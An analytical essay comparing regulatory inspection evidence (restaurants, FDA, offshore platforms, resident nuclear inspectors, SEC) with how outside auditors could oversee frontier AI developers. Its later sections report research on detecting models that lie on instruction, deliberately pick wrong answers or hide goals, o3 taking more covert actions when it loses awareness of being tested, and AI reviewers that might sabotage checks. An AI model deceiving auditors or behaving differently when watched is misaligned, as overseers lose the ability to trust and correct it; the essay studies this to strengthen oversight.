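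Familiarity seems to have the opposite effect. In October 2003 the regulator closed its Corpus Christi office, and inspectors based at Lake Jackson took over the area's platforms. The typical inspector now had fewer earlier visits to the platform he was inspecting, and sanctions became harsher relative to other districts. The closure also changed travel distances, so reduced familiarity may not fully explain the harsher sanctions. But the result agrees with Florida's, in an industry where the inspector's decision costs far more.

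Neither larger teams nor less familiar inspectors had a significant effect on spills, injuries and other incidents over the following six or twelve months. The sanctions may have been too weak to change what companies spent on safety. Companies also reported these incidents themselves, so the figures may be incomplete. The study is therefore better evidence about what inspectors were willing to record than about whether platforms became safer.

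### When the company knows the date

The value of a visit depends on whether the company expects it, as well as on who visits. The pandemic created a useful comparison. From May 2020, Maricopa County in Arizona scheduled routine food inspections in advance and carried them out by video at places with vulnerable people, such as hospitals and nursing homes. Most other food businesses continued to get unannounced inspections in person. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared the two groups before and after the change.

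The number of violations detected fell by 41% in the video inspections. Some of that drop could be because inspectors see less through a camera than they would on site. Makofske therefore looked separately at five violations that inspectors detect with tests in both formats. Detection of these fell by 53% compared with the trend in ordinary inspections, and returned to its old level at the next in-person visit. The most likely reason is that kitchens fixed problems for the scheduled video inspection and let them recur afterwards.

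A scheduled inspection can thus record the day's conditions accurately but give a misleading picture of the rest of the year. A similar reduction in the detection probability *d* in the earlier formula could change whether a company lies. If half of all reports are audited, the penalty is 20 and *d* is 0.2, the expected penalty for a false report is 2, twice the gain from lying. If *d* falls by 53%, the expected penalty drops to 0.94, which is less than the gain.

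Compliance may also have suffered. At the first ordinary visit after the video period, inspectors found 28% more violations in total than before the pandemic rules. Makofske interprets this as a sign of weaker deterrence, since a business that expects an easy inspection has less reason to keep its standards up. That seems reasonable, although hospitals and nursing homes were under exceptional strain in those years, and comparing them with other food businesses may not fully remove the effects of that strain.

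Businesses can also anticipate an inspection that nobody has announced. *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises* (Makofske, 2021) uses the fact that inspectors in Las Vegas often check several food outlets in the same casino, hotel or shopping mall during one visit. Once the inspector is in the building, the remaining kitchens can expect to be inspected. *Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition* (Dechenaux and Andrew, 2019) models firms that choose both how far to comply and how much to spend on avoiding detection. In this model, unannounced inspections produce more compliance than announced ones in some circumstances but not others.

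An AI developer will usually know when evaluators are coming, because it has to set up their access, but inspectors can still keep secret which records they will check. If a regulator requires a company to store its logs and later picks a few past dates to examine, the company can't go back and improve its conduct on those dates. To hide misconduct, it would have to delete or falsify records, which is riskier than behaving well during a week when it expects inspectors.

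### The case for and against industry specialists

An industry specialist, someone with training or work experience in the industry inspected, should know where to look for problems. The FDA findings on recent practice and the sterilisation course give this some support. But those investigators learned from the agency's courses and from doing inspections, so the findings don't show that former drug-company employees inspect better. They suggest that a regulator can build at least some expertise itself.

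Specialists may also share the industry's view of what is normal. Muehlenbachs and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Makkai and Braithwaite, which found that nursing-home inspectors who identified with the industry in a survey were more likely to rate homes as compliant. Such inspectors may sincerely think that a practice is fine because everyone they have worked with does it, and a ban on gifts would not change that.

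Inspectors may also hope for a job with the companies they inspect. The government investigation in the Gulf found that companies had offered inspectors gifts and employment. In 2011 the offshore regulator told district staff to withdraw from dealings with any company where they had family or had previously worked, and about 30% of them withdrew from at least one. That figure suggests how close staff were to the companies, but it doesn't show how those staff had inspected.

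Macher and colleagues doubt that career hopes explain much of the variation at the FDA, even though many of its staff eventually leave for the companies they regulated. They argue that if investigators were going easy on future employers, training and experience should not increase the chance of a sanction. This argument is only partly convincing, because two of the three training courses that had an effect reduced that chance. Ambition might also make investigators stricter, if they hope to impress future employers by finding subtle faults.

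A better test would be to follow individual inspectors into and out of industry jobs. Muehlenbachs and colleagues did not know where their inspectors had worked before or afterwards, so they could not examine whether career concerns affected enforcement. The evidence that inspectors who feel close to an industry are more lenient is therefore stronger than the evidence that job moves cause the leniency.

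A withdrawal rule like the Gulf's would be a problem in AI because there are so few frontier developers that a specialist who had worked for two of them might be barred from inspecting much of the field. A regulator could instead pair the specialist with someone who has never worked in the industry. The outsider would miss technical problems that the specialist sees, but could ask why a commonly accepted practice is safe, and would be present when the specialist decided what to leave out of the report.

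## Distance and resident inspectors: US nuclear plants

The inspectors in Gujarat, Florida and the Gulf of Mexico made short visits, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own employees full time at every operating American nuclear power plant. They see much of what happens between formal inspections, and the company can't tidy up just before they arrive. Even so, a plant's distance from the regulator's offices seems to matter, which suggests that being close to a company isn't enough to oversee it well.

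### What residents see and who supports them

The NRC's predecessor tried out on-site inspectors between 1974 and 1976, and the NRC assigned its first twenty in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors. An NRC backgrounder of December 2022 puts their number at about 150, with at least two at each plant and some at fuel factories and construction sites.

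Residents go into the control room and read the operators' logbook. They walk through the plant's buildings, watch operators run the plant, and observe tests and repairs of important equipment. They also check the plant's corrective action documents, its own records of problems and fixes, to see whether the plant made the fixes. Employees can bring them safety allegations, and after an incident the residents give the NRC its first evaluation of what happened. They sometimes inspect at night and on weekends.

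Some residents come from the Navy's nuclear programme, others from the industry, and some straight from college. They must pass an examination before a board of at least three people and take a refresher course on their type of reactor every three years. Under the NRC's training rules, an apprentice who has completed the first two phases of the training programme and a readiness assessment may be assigned to a site and do a resident's basic tasks independently before finishing the programme. Two plants with the same number of residents may therefore have inspectors with very different amounts of experience.

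Residents report to one of four regional offices, which handle most of the oversight. The manual chapter *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* (2025) says a regional manager should talk to the residents at each of his or her sites several times a week, visit one of those sites every quarter, and watch each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable. The manager discusses findings with the residents before they present them to the plant, and oversees decisions on how serious a finding is and whether to penalise the company. Specialists from the regions and headquarters also inspect the plants. Headquarters support for residents seems to have needed some attention. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Supporting the Nuclear Front Line* reports that, after an audit by the agency's Inspector General, the licensing division held meetings in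 2014 and 2015 to remind its staff how to work with residents.

The same chapter requires managers to ensure that inspectors do not track or chart minor issues over time. This may keep resident inspectors focused on serious risks, but it also discourages the people who are at the plant every day from documenting a slow decline.

### Plants far from the regional office

Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, used the regulator's administrative data to ask why safety differs so much between plants that follow the same strict rules. They measured distance from each plant to the NRC's regional office. An earlier version (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2024) covered all US nuclear plants and found that those farther from the regional office had more safety incidents and employees who were less well trained for emergencies, even though resident inspectors were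 present every day.

Emergency training matters because staff may have to do something they have never done outside a drill. In its review of the NRC's work in 2010, the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that response teams at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina were not in place within the required time after the plant's owner declared an emergency. Workers didn't know how to activate the automated system that summons the teams.

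Amore and colleagues attribute part of the difference between plants to the NRC disproportionately assigning less experienced inspectors to more distant plants. Doubling an inspector's experience raises the staff's emergency training score by 0.3 percentage points. The 2025 version of the paper equates this to about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses for the industry.

The 0.3-point gain is small. The $1.2 billion figure is large, but it is probably less certain because it also depends on an estimate of how much revenue plants lose when training is worse. Both figures estimate the effect of experience rather than the total gap between near and distant plants, which also depends on how unevenly the NRC distributes its experienced staff.

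It is less clear why the NRC assigns inspectors this way. Perhaps experienced inspectors have more say over where they live, and few of them choose a remote plant. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2025) sets up indicators to track the agency's ability to recruit and keep resident inspectors.

Sending veterans to remote plants would take them away from other plants, but could still produce a net gain. Suppose that a near plant has two residents with eight years' experience each, a distant plant has two with two years each, and every doubling of a team's average experience raises its plant's score by 0.3 points. If the NRC swaps one resident from each plant, both teams average five years. The near plant's score falls by 0.2 points and the distant plant's rises by 0.4. The numbers of years are invented, but spreading experience more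 evenly will produce a net gain whenever each doubling has the same effect, because an extra year adds more to a novice than to a veteran.

Resident inspectors are on site every working day whether the regional office is near or far, so a shortage of visits by residents can't explain the differences. Expertise explains part of the apparent effect of proximity. This is consistent with the FDA evidence, where investigators' recent practice made a sanction more likely. It need not conflict with the Florida evidence, where inspectors new to a restaurant found more problems, because an inspector can be new to a site but have decades of experience in the job.

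### What else distance might stand for

A remote plant may also struggle to hire and keep good staff. If experienced engineers and experienced inspectors both prefer to live elsewhere, the plant will have worse training scores and a less experienced resident, even if the resident has no influence on training. Comparing the same plant under different residents avoids much of this problem, but as in the FDA study, the plant may change at the same time as its inspector.

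The NRC's regional offices also differ in how they identify and resolve findings. In 2013 GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, recommended that the NRC analyse why, and the NRC agreed. If a region with scattered plants is also laxer, its plants will look worse for a reason unrelated to distance. Comparing plants within one region would reduce this problem.

Residents at remote plants could also get less support. Managers can phone any plant equally easily, but specialists take longer to travel to a remote one. The manual limits this problem by setting minimum numbers of visits, at least for managers. Inexperienced residents probably need support most, so inexperience and reduced support may make each other's effects worse.

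The incident counts are harder to interpret than the training scores, because good oversight can make a plant safer and also make it report more of what goes wrong. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, examine both effects together, using incidents that French nuclear stations reported between 2008 and 2015 and the budgets of the local commissions that monitor them. In the American case, the recorded gap in incidents understates the true gap if weaker oversight leads distant plants to report less, and overstates it if distant plants simply report more candidly. Training scores avoid this problem if examiners mark the drills equally strictly at every plant.

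### Visits, information and deterrence

Being near a company can help a regulator in three ways. Inspectors may visit more often, which raises the chance of an audit, *a* in the earlier formula. They may learn more from each visit, or from contacts between visits, which raises the detection probability, *d*. The company may also behave better because it thinks the regulator would catch misconduct. This deterrence depends on what the company believes *a* and *d* are, which may differ from their true values.

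In *Coping practices and the spatial dimension of authority design*, Kaplaner and Steinebach examined 2,298 routine environmental inspections of 801 industrial plants in the German state of Baden-Württemberg between 2013 and 2020. The law requires a visit every one, two or three years, depending on how much risk a plant poses. They used 1,497 intervals between inspections to calculate how many days early or late the inspections were.

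Each hour of driving from the authority's office delayed an inspection by 17 to 21 days relative to its due date. The typical drive took just under an hour. The estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level in most versions of the model and narrowly missed that level in two. Distance mainly explained why inspectors reached remote plants late, and was less useful for explaining why they reached some nearby plants early.

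A delay of 20 days is about 5% of a one-year interval and 2% of a three-year one, so the effect is small. Legal deadlines presumably limit how far inspectors can neglect a distant plant. The study didn't measure pollution, so it can't show that the delays did any harm. Relative to the due date, inspectors visited high-risk plants 51 to 77 days later than low-risk ones, mostly because they visited low-risk plants early. Low-risk plants have longer inspection intervals, which leave more room for planning.

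Inspections came about two months sooner when the plant's operator had hired a state-certified private expert to collect the information and arrange the visit. But the operator chooses the expert and knows when the inspector is coming, and evidence from Gujarat and Arizona gives reasons to worry about both.

*Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* (Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011) is mainly about deterrence. The SEC is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices companies' financial reports. The study covers 331 companies that announced between January 1997 and June 2002 that accounting irregularities had inflated their published profits, and about 11,400 that made no such correction. For each county, Kedia and Rajgopal subtracted its share of all listed companies from its share of the corrections. If misreporting has nothing to do with location, a county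 with 10% of the companies should have about 10% of the corrections.

Counties within 100 km of the SEC's headquarters or one of its five regional offices had fewer than their share of corrections. The paper states that more distant counties were three and a half times as likely to have one, but that ratio looks like a mistake. It compares a reduction of 0.1 correcting companies *per county* with 0.028, the fraction of *companies* that made corrections. The sample has 985 counties and 331 corrections, or about 0.34 per county, so a reduction of 0.1 is a smaller but still considerable drop of roughly a third from the average.

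These data leave out undetected fraud, because a company that gets away with it never corrects its accounts, but this probably doesn't explain the result. If the SEC and local whistleblowers catch nearby offenders more often, nearby counties should have more corrections for the same amount of cheating, and they had fewer. A more serious worry is that companies near New York or Washington differ from others in ways that affect their accounting. The result held after adjustments for county growth, the quality of state courts, and attention from analysts and large investors, although other differences could still matter.

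Kedia and Rajgopal offer two reasons why companies near the SEC's offices might behave better. One is that their managers may know more about the SEC, because they meet its staff, hire its former accountants and lawyers, and see neighbouring firms under investigation. The other is that the SEC may be more likely to pursue them. SEC officials regarded travel as a significant cost, and between 1991 and 2001 the number of cases the SEC opened grew by 65% while its staff grew by only 27%.

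The SEC favoured nearby targets, but by the paper's calculation, being close raised the likelihood of enforcement after a correction by only about 4% of its average level. If that is right, managers' beliefs about the SEC may have mattered more than its actions. The evidence for this is indirect, because the SEC keeps informal inquiries confidential and the study could count only formal actions.

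Misreporting was also lower in counties where the SEC had already acted against more than two companies. One or two earlier cases made no detectable difference. Managers may need to see the SEC act against several nearby companies before they change their minds about the risk. Alternatively, the SEC may already have caught the worst offenders in those counties, which Kedia and Rajgopal say they cannot rule out.

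A regulator would respond differently to each of these effects. More travel money could fix late visits, and publicity about enforcement might improve deterrence without any visits. Neither would help much at a nuclear plant where the resident inspector is present every day but doesn't yet know what to look for.

### When the inspector gets too close

The obvious objection to resident inspectors is capture, in which regulators adopt the interests of the companies they regulate. Residents usually live in the same town as the plant's employees and depend on their cooperation every day. On the Gulf's oil platforms, sanctions became harsher after less familiar inspectors took over, and those inspectors only flew in for visits.

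The NRC has several safeguards to keep resident inspectors objective. It discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. Each resident must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers assess residents' objectivity in every annual appraisal. When managers visit, they look at whether the resident checks the company's information independently and reports conditions accurately. They also tour the plant themselves, so they can compare what they see with the resident's account.

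Managers also ask the company for its view of the inspectors. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism, and a company may be the first to notice antagonism. But a resident who knows that the plant's executives will talk to her boss has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The manual requires managers to check whether complaints are valid before acting on them. It gives them no equivalent way to learn that an inspector is too lenient, since no company will complain about that.

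The NRC has relaxed its limits on how long resident inspectors can stay at a plant. In 1997 they had to relocate after five years, and staff were planning a trial of a seven-year limit. The NRC (2013) edition of the objectivity chapter set a maximum of seven years. The March 2025 edition no longer contains that limit and does not restrict total time in the job as long as performance is acceptable. That edition was still current in August 2026, according to a contents list issued that month (NRC, 2026). Unless another rule still sets a limit, a resident can now stay at one plant indefinitely.

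There is little evidence on whether the safeguards work. The NRC (1997) staff paper stated that the five-year rule "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, a cautious judgement by an agency about its own policy. The paper describes the aim as a balance between objectivity and experience, and the finding on training scores suggests that experience deserves considerable weight. That finding doesn't show that long stays at one plant are harmless, because an inspector could also gain experience by working at five plants for four years each, with less time to form friendships at any of them.

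Some resident inspectors do find and report problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, praised them for "outstanding catches" at the Oconee, Browns Ferry and Kewaunee plants, where they noticed safety problems before these led to serious events. The Union selected these three examples, and its review also describes failures at plants that had resident inspectors. One owner stopped routinely replacing safety components before it had a programme to monitor their ageing, and an electrical device that had outlived its service life failed and disabled critical equipment. Backchecks at a sample of plants could show whether resident inspectors miss or excuse more problems the longer they stay at a plant.

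### Residents at AI developers

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites the NRC's resident inspectors as the model for full-time auditors inside AI developers. Scher considers how governments could verify an international agreement to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The auditors would come from an international authority and look for banned research. Judging whether a permitted AI model is safe would be a different task, though it might need much the same access.

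Scher thinks on-site auditors would provide stronger evidence than requiring developers to keep records and hand them over on request, but expects developers to accept record-keeping more readily. For organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, the paper rates automated methods above both. Software would screen the developer's code, and classifiers would monitor its models' inputs and outputs, passing only suspicious cases to a person.

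This ranking reflects how different AI development is from running a reactor. A nuclear resident can see a leaking valve or an operator skipping a step. An AI resident who walked around the office would mostly see people at computers, while the models ran in a data centre elsewhere. An inspector with a suitable account could read the logs equally well from another city, but one without an account would learn little about what the models were doing, even sitting next to the engineers. The nearest equivalent of a nuclear resident's freedom to enter the control room is permission to open any log or code repository without asking first.

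Being on site would still help inspectors learn things that nobody writes down. Kedia and Rajgopal draw on a distinction between information that is easy to put into words, such as the price of gold, and information that is vague or hard to recognise as important. Distance makes only the second kind harder to convey. That kind includes a team's unease about an evaluation score, but not the score itself. An employee might also find it easier to mention a worry to an inspector she sees at lunch than to write to an authority abroad.

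Inspectors and software would both miss some violations. Scher notes that outsiders would have to verify that the automated review happens every time it should, and that the AI doing the reviewing can't be tricked and isn't sabotaging the check. A resident could help by testing the review with planted violations and following up on what it flags. Research on hidden equipment is a harder problem, because no inspector on the main site would notice a machine with eight high-end AI chips in another building. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than such a machine provides.

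Some of the NRC's safeguards would be awkward for an AI regulator to copy. Sending a resident to another site for a week would mean sending them to a competitor, and developers guard their methods closely. A new programme would also have no experienced inspectors. The NRC (2026), in a guide that appears to cover fuel facilities, typically allows about three months' overlap between an outgoing resident and the replacement so that the newcomer can learn the site. An AI regulator could do the same from its second round of postings. Until then, it could put its strongest technical people at the developers that headquarters finds hardest to follow from a distance.

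## How much model access an AI auditor needs: the experiments

AI developers are reluctant to let outsiders look inside their models because seeing a model's internals can make it easier to copy, and a copy would be worth a great deal to a competitor. Regulators therefore need to know roughly how much more an auditor finds with each extra degree of access, and whether something easier for developers to grant would work as well. Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying three resources together: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and the auditor's computing power.

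### How the experiments work

Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do a single audit task. They used models and replies for which they already knew the right answer. They gave the probe a fixed allowance of the three resources, trained it on some of the cases and tested it on others, and repeated this for every combination of allowances. They then drew lines, like contours on a map, through the combinations with which the probe did equally well. If a line connects deep access and few queries with shallow access and many queries, an auditor who can't get deep access could ask for more queries instead.

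At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. The next level adds the raw score (the logit) that a yes-or-no model converts into its answer, or the probabilities that a language model uses to choose its words. Higher levels add activations from the hidden layers, which are the numbers a neural network computes at the stages between its input and its output. The experiments add the layer nearest the output first and then work back towards the input.

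In these experiments, computing power means only the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the probe, which ranges from 500 to 200,000. A human audit team would probably spend most of its computing budget on running the audited model, often on long tasks with many attempts. The team may therefore still need a large computing budget, even where a bigger probe makes little difference in the experiments.

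The fairness task uses mean absolute error, the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true value. If the true value is 0.20 and the probe's estimate is 0.26, the error is 0.06. The other two tasks use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

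The detection probability *d* in the earlier formula depends on how many false alarms the auditor accepts, so AUROC alone does not determine it. Suppose the suspicion scores for lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 1% of honest replies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 then catches about 72% of lies, one with 0.90 about 30%, and one with 0.67 about 4%. A small drop in AUROC near the top of the scale can therefore greatly reduce the share of lies caught.

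### Fairness gaps

Imagine a model that decides who gets a loan. Its fairness gap, or demographic parity gap, is the difference between its approval rates for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models to make yes-or-no decisions on synthetic data. During training they rewarded the gap in some models and penalised it in others, so the gaps varied widely. The probe estimated each model's gap from 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries and the model's answers, with half the queries from each group.

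More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers alone gave quite accurate estimates.

This makes sense because the gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs, and the main difficulty is having too few of them. If a model approves half of each group and an auditor simply compares approval rates, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 with two people per group and 0.1 with fifty. Looking at the hidden layers does little to make up for a small sample.

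### A developer who answers a different question

A remote auditor has to trust that the developer ran the query it received. In the second experiment, a dishonest developer runs a different input and returns the result as if it belonged to the auditor's query. A lender could do this to hide a rejection. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small models and gave the probe equal numbers of honest and swapped responses. For each swap, they chose the input most like the real query among those that got the opposite answer with similar confidence.

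When the probe received only the yes-or-no answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A false "yes" looks the same as an honest one, so detecting the false one would require knowing how that particular model treats that particular input, which would amount to having a copy of the model.

Access helped much more here. Averaged over the query and probe sizes, the logit raised AUROC by 0.08 and the last hidden layer by 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this layer keeps information about the input that later layers lose, which makes a mismatch with the auditor's query easier to notice. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per model.

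Those gains bring the average to about 0.69, so the test is far from reliable even with access to every layer. The average includes combinations with very few queries, so a well-resourced auditor would do better.

The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats, which the auditor can't know in advance. In another version of the experiment, the developer chose the most similar input with the opposite answer and ignored confidence. Those inputs tended to lie close to the model's boundary between yes and no, so their logits were near zero. A probe given only the logit caught the swaps almost perfectly.

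In both versions, the simulated developer always handed over genuine activations from the wrong input, so neither version tested forged activations. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking consistent activations across many layers is harder than flipping an answer, which seems right, but they didn't test it. An auditor could also send the same queries from an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it can't work for a model that only the company's staff can use.

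### Lies told by language models

The third task used real language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The replies came from Liars' Bench, a dataset that labels each reply as honest or a lie. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. For example, when Llama was instructed to deceive and asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, it replied that Bishkek was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model answers correctly under neutral conditions.

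| AUROC, average over the four models | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

(The 0.73 is the 0.90 below it minus the reported gain from more transcripts.) Thirty times as many transcripts didn't quite make up for lacking access to one hidden layer, and the best result needed both the extra transcripts and the hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

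Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, which raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The layer closest to the output presumably already combines information about the statement with information about the model's upcoming response, so earlier layers add little. In the swapping task, by contrast, the probe needed traces of the original input, which are strongest in the layers closest to the input.

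Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, the score also kept improving with deeper layers, and more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. An access rule that a regulator bases on one model might therefore be wrong for another.

The experiment probably understates what an auditor could do from text alone. The probe receives each reply as word counts compressed into 128 numbers, plus a measure of the reply's length. This discards word order, and the probe contains no information about geography, whereas a person with an atlas would catch the Bishkek lie immediately. Access to a model's internals should matter more when nobody can check the truth elsewhere, such as when a model denies knowing something dangerous.

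Goyal and colleagues tested the trained probes on lies of this kind. In one set, a user states a harmful aim and asks whether the model knows the answer to a question about weapons or hacking, and the model falsely says it doesn't. In another, the model deliberately picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a third, it describes its character as the opposite of what it normally claims.

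Probes given all the layers and all the data had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie, but only 0.67 on the new ones. On the wrong-option lies, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts did no better than chance (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral). Detection of those lies was worse with access to hidden layers than with word probabilities alone. When probes had access to hidden layers, more training data also lowered their average score on new lies, with most of the drop coming after about 560 transcripts.

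This is probably because the probes partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie. They never receive the instruction, but the activations come from a model that has just processed it. Llama's results fit this explanation, since its probe's performance dropped least on the lies about character, where the instructions can also tell the model to lie. Word probabilities carried over better, perhaps because they are cruder.

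A real auditor would have the same problem. Training a lie detector requires examples of known lies. The easiest way to get them is to tell the model to lie, but people worry most about the lies a model tells without being asked to.

### How far the trade-offs generalise

The contour charts, which show how one resource can replace another, plot the best of 64 runs for each combination. Goyal and colleagues picked those runs by their test scores, which a real auditor couldn't do without already knowing the answers. They also report averages, and for lie detection the typical standard deviation between training runs on the same data is only about 0.008, less than the difference between 0.90 and 0.92. But the standard deviation was 0.131 for the least stable result in the lie experiment, which used 100 transcripts, one hidden layer and the smallest probe on Qwen. An auditor who accepted fewer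 transcripts in exchange for a hidden layer could therefore get a probe that scores well below the one on the chart.

In the other two tasks, the audited models had five inputs and 56 hidden units each, so there is little reason to expect their exact trade-offs to hold for a frontier model. The reasons behind the results are more likely to carry over, since a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, whatever the model's size.

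The probes may also be poor detectors. Goyal and colleagues describe each score as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a better method might score higher. So the study can show that a certain amount of access was enough for a certain score, but not that an auditor needs that much. The probes also had no access to weights, training data or internal documents, and their design didn't allow for retraining the model or choosing each question based on the previous answer.

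### The auditing game

Human auditors can do all of that, so a test with people is a useful complement. In an auditing game, researchers deliberately give a model a flaw and other people try to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the model pursued a goal without revealing it. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only send queries and read replies did not.

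One team's failure is weak evidence about query-only auditing, because even a team with a 50% chance of success would often fail. Five failures would be much more convincing, since five such teams would all fail only about 3% of the time. A single team's result also depends on its skill and on which idea it happens to try first.

The successful team had two advantages, the weights and the training data, and the comparison doesn't show which one mattered. Training data counts as outside-the-box access, so the game may support giving auditors access to the company's records as much as to the model's weights.

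Still, the format has an advantage over an ordinary audit because the organisers know which flaws were planted. A regulator could repeat the game with many teams, different flaws and randomly assigned access, and directly estimate *d* for each grade of access. This would be expensive because each trial takes a skilled team's time.

### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues made an early case for deeper access in 2024. They warned that black-box auditors, who see only a model's inputs and outputs, can't try many of the possible inputs and can misidentify the causes of its behaviour. A newer argument is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

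*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a joint post by Apollo Research and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues for such access, citing an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers removed passages about being tested from o3's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages reduced the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. If o3 is typical, an ordinary test could understate a problem by almost half. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which black-box access doesn't normally allow.

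A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that appeared in the text. The 6.5% figure depends on the accuracy of Anthropic's tools for detecting unspoken awareness, which nobody can observe directly. Goyal and colleagues' results on new kinds of lies are a reason for caution about their accuracy.

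Apollo wants outside evaluators to get at least the raw chain of thought, the activations, the ability to retrain the model, and versions with weaker safeguards. It also proposes a parity rule, under which outsiders would get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. This seems sensible because a regulator wouldn't have to predict which technique will matter next year, but it wouldn't help if the developer's own evaluators had looked at very little.

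Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it specialises in detecting deception by AI models, and says it has worked with all the frontier developers on pre-release evaluations, so deeper access would make its services more useful. That doesn't make its argument wrong, and Apollo is well placed to know what current access prevents. But the post's claim that evaluators "require" white-box access goes further than the evidence. According to Goyal and colleagues, *Benchmarking deception probes via black-to-white performance boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2026) found only a weak advantage for white-box detectors over black-box ones. The o3 experiment supports letting evaluators change what a model reasons about more than it supports letting them read every layer.

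Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, partly to clarify the EU's call for "appropriate" access. The table shows what each level gives an evaluator, using the company's own test results to illustrate access to information.

| Level | Access to the model | Company's own test results | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Brief statements, such as yes-or-no assurances | A minor update or a low-risk model |
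| AL2 | Grey-box, such as word probabilities, some activations and retraining on the evaluator's data | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box, including full activations and control over how retraining works | Full reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

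On this scale, grey-box access already includes the single hidden layer that helped so much with lie detection. Goyal and colleagues' lie experiment therefore supports AL2 over AL1 but provides little support for AL3. The levels also combine access to the model with access to information about it, although an auditor may need a lot of one and little of the other.

Auditors also need time to make use of their access. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Teams with up to three weeks usually have no time to design a new test or repeat one that failed, so a week of access to a model's activations may achieve little unless the team's tools are ready beforehand.

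Brundage and colleagues say auditors need at least black-box access with generous query limits, and that checking some claims requires access to versions the company won't release. They also want auditors to see meeting notes and decision logs. Even the minimum isn't always available. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, for example, could not query the main model involved.

### Theft, trade secrets and privacy

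Developers have serious reasons to resist giving evaluators deeper access. An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. Someone who tests safety filters closely learns how to get around them, and someone with a version that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators who work for several developers may accidentally carry one company's methods to another. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but a stolen frontier model would be very hard to get back.

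*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the risks created by each kind of model access. The report comes from a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, and draws on 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The report rates reading a model's internals as a high risk for theft. It rates sending queries as a medium risk, because a competitor can train an imitation on the model's answers. It considers changing a model's internals the most dangerous overall, since an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw.

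These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real incidents they describe did not involve evaluators. The closest example is from 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. That leak is a good argument against sending out copies, but a weaker one against access through an interface or on the company's premises, where the weights stay on the developer's own machines.

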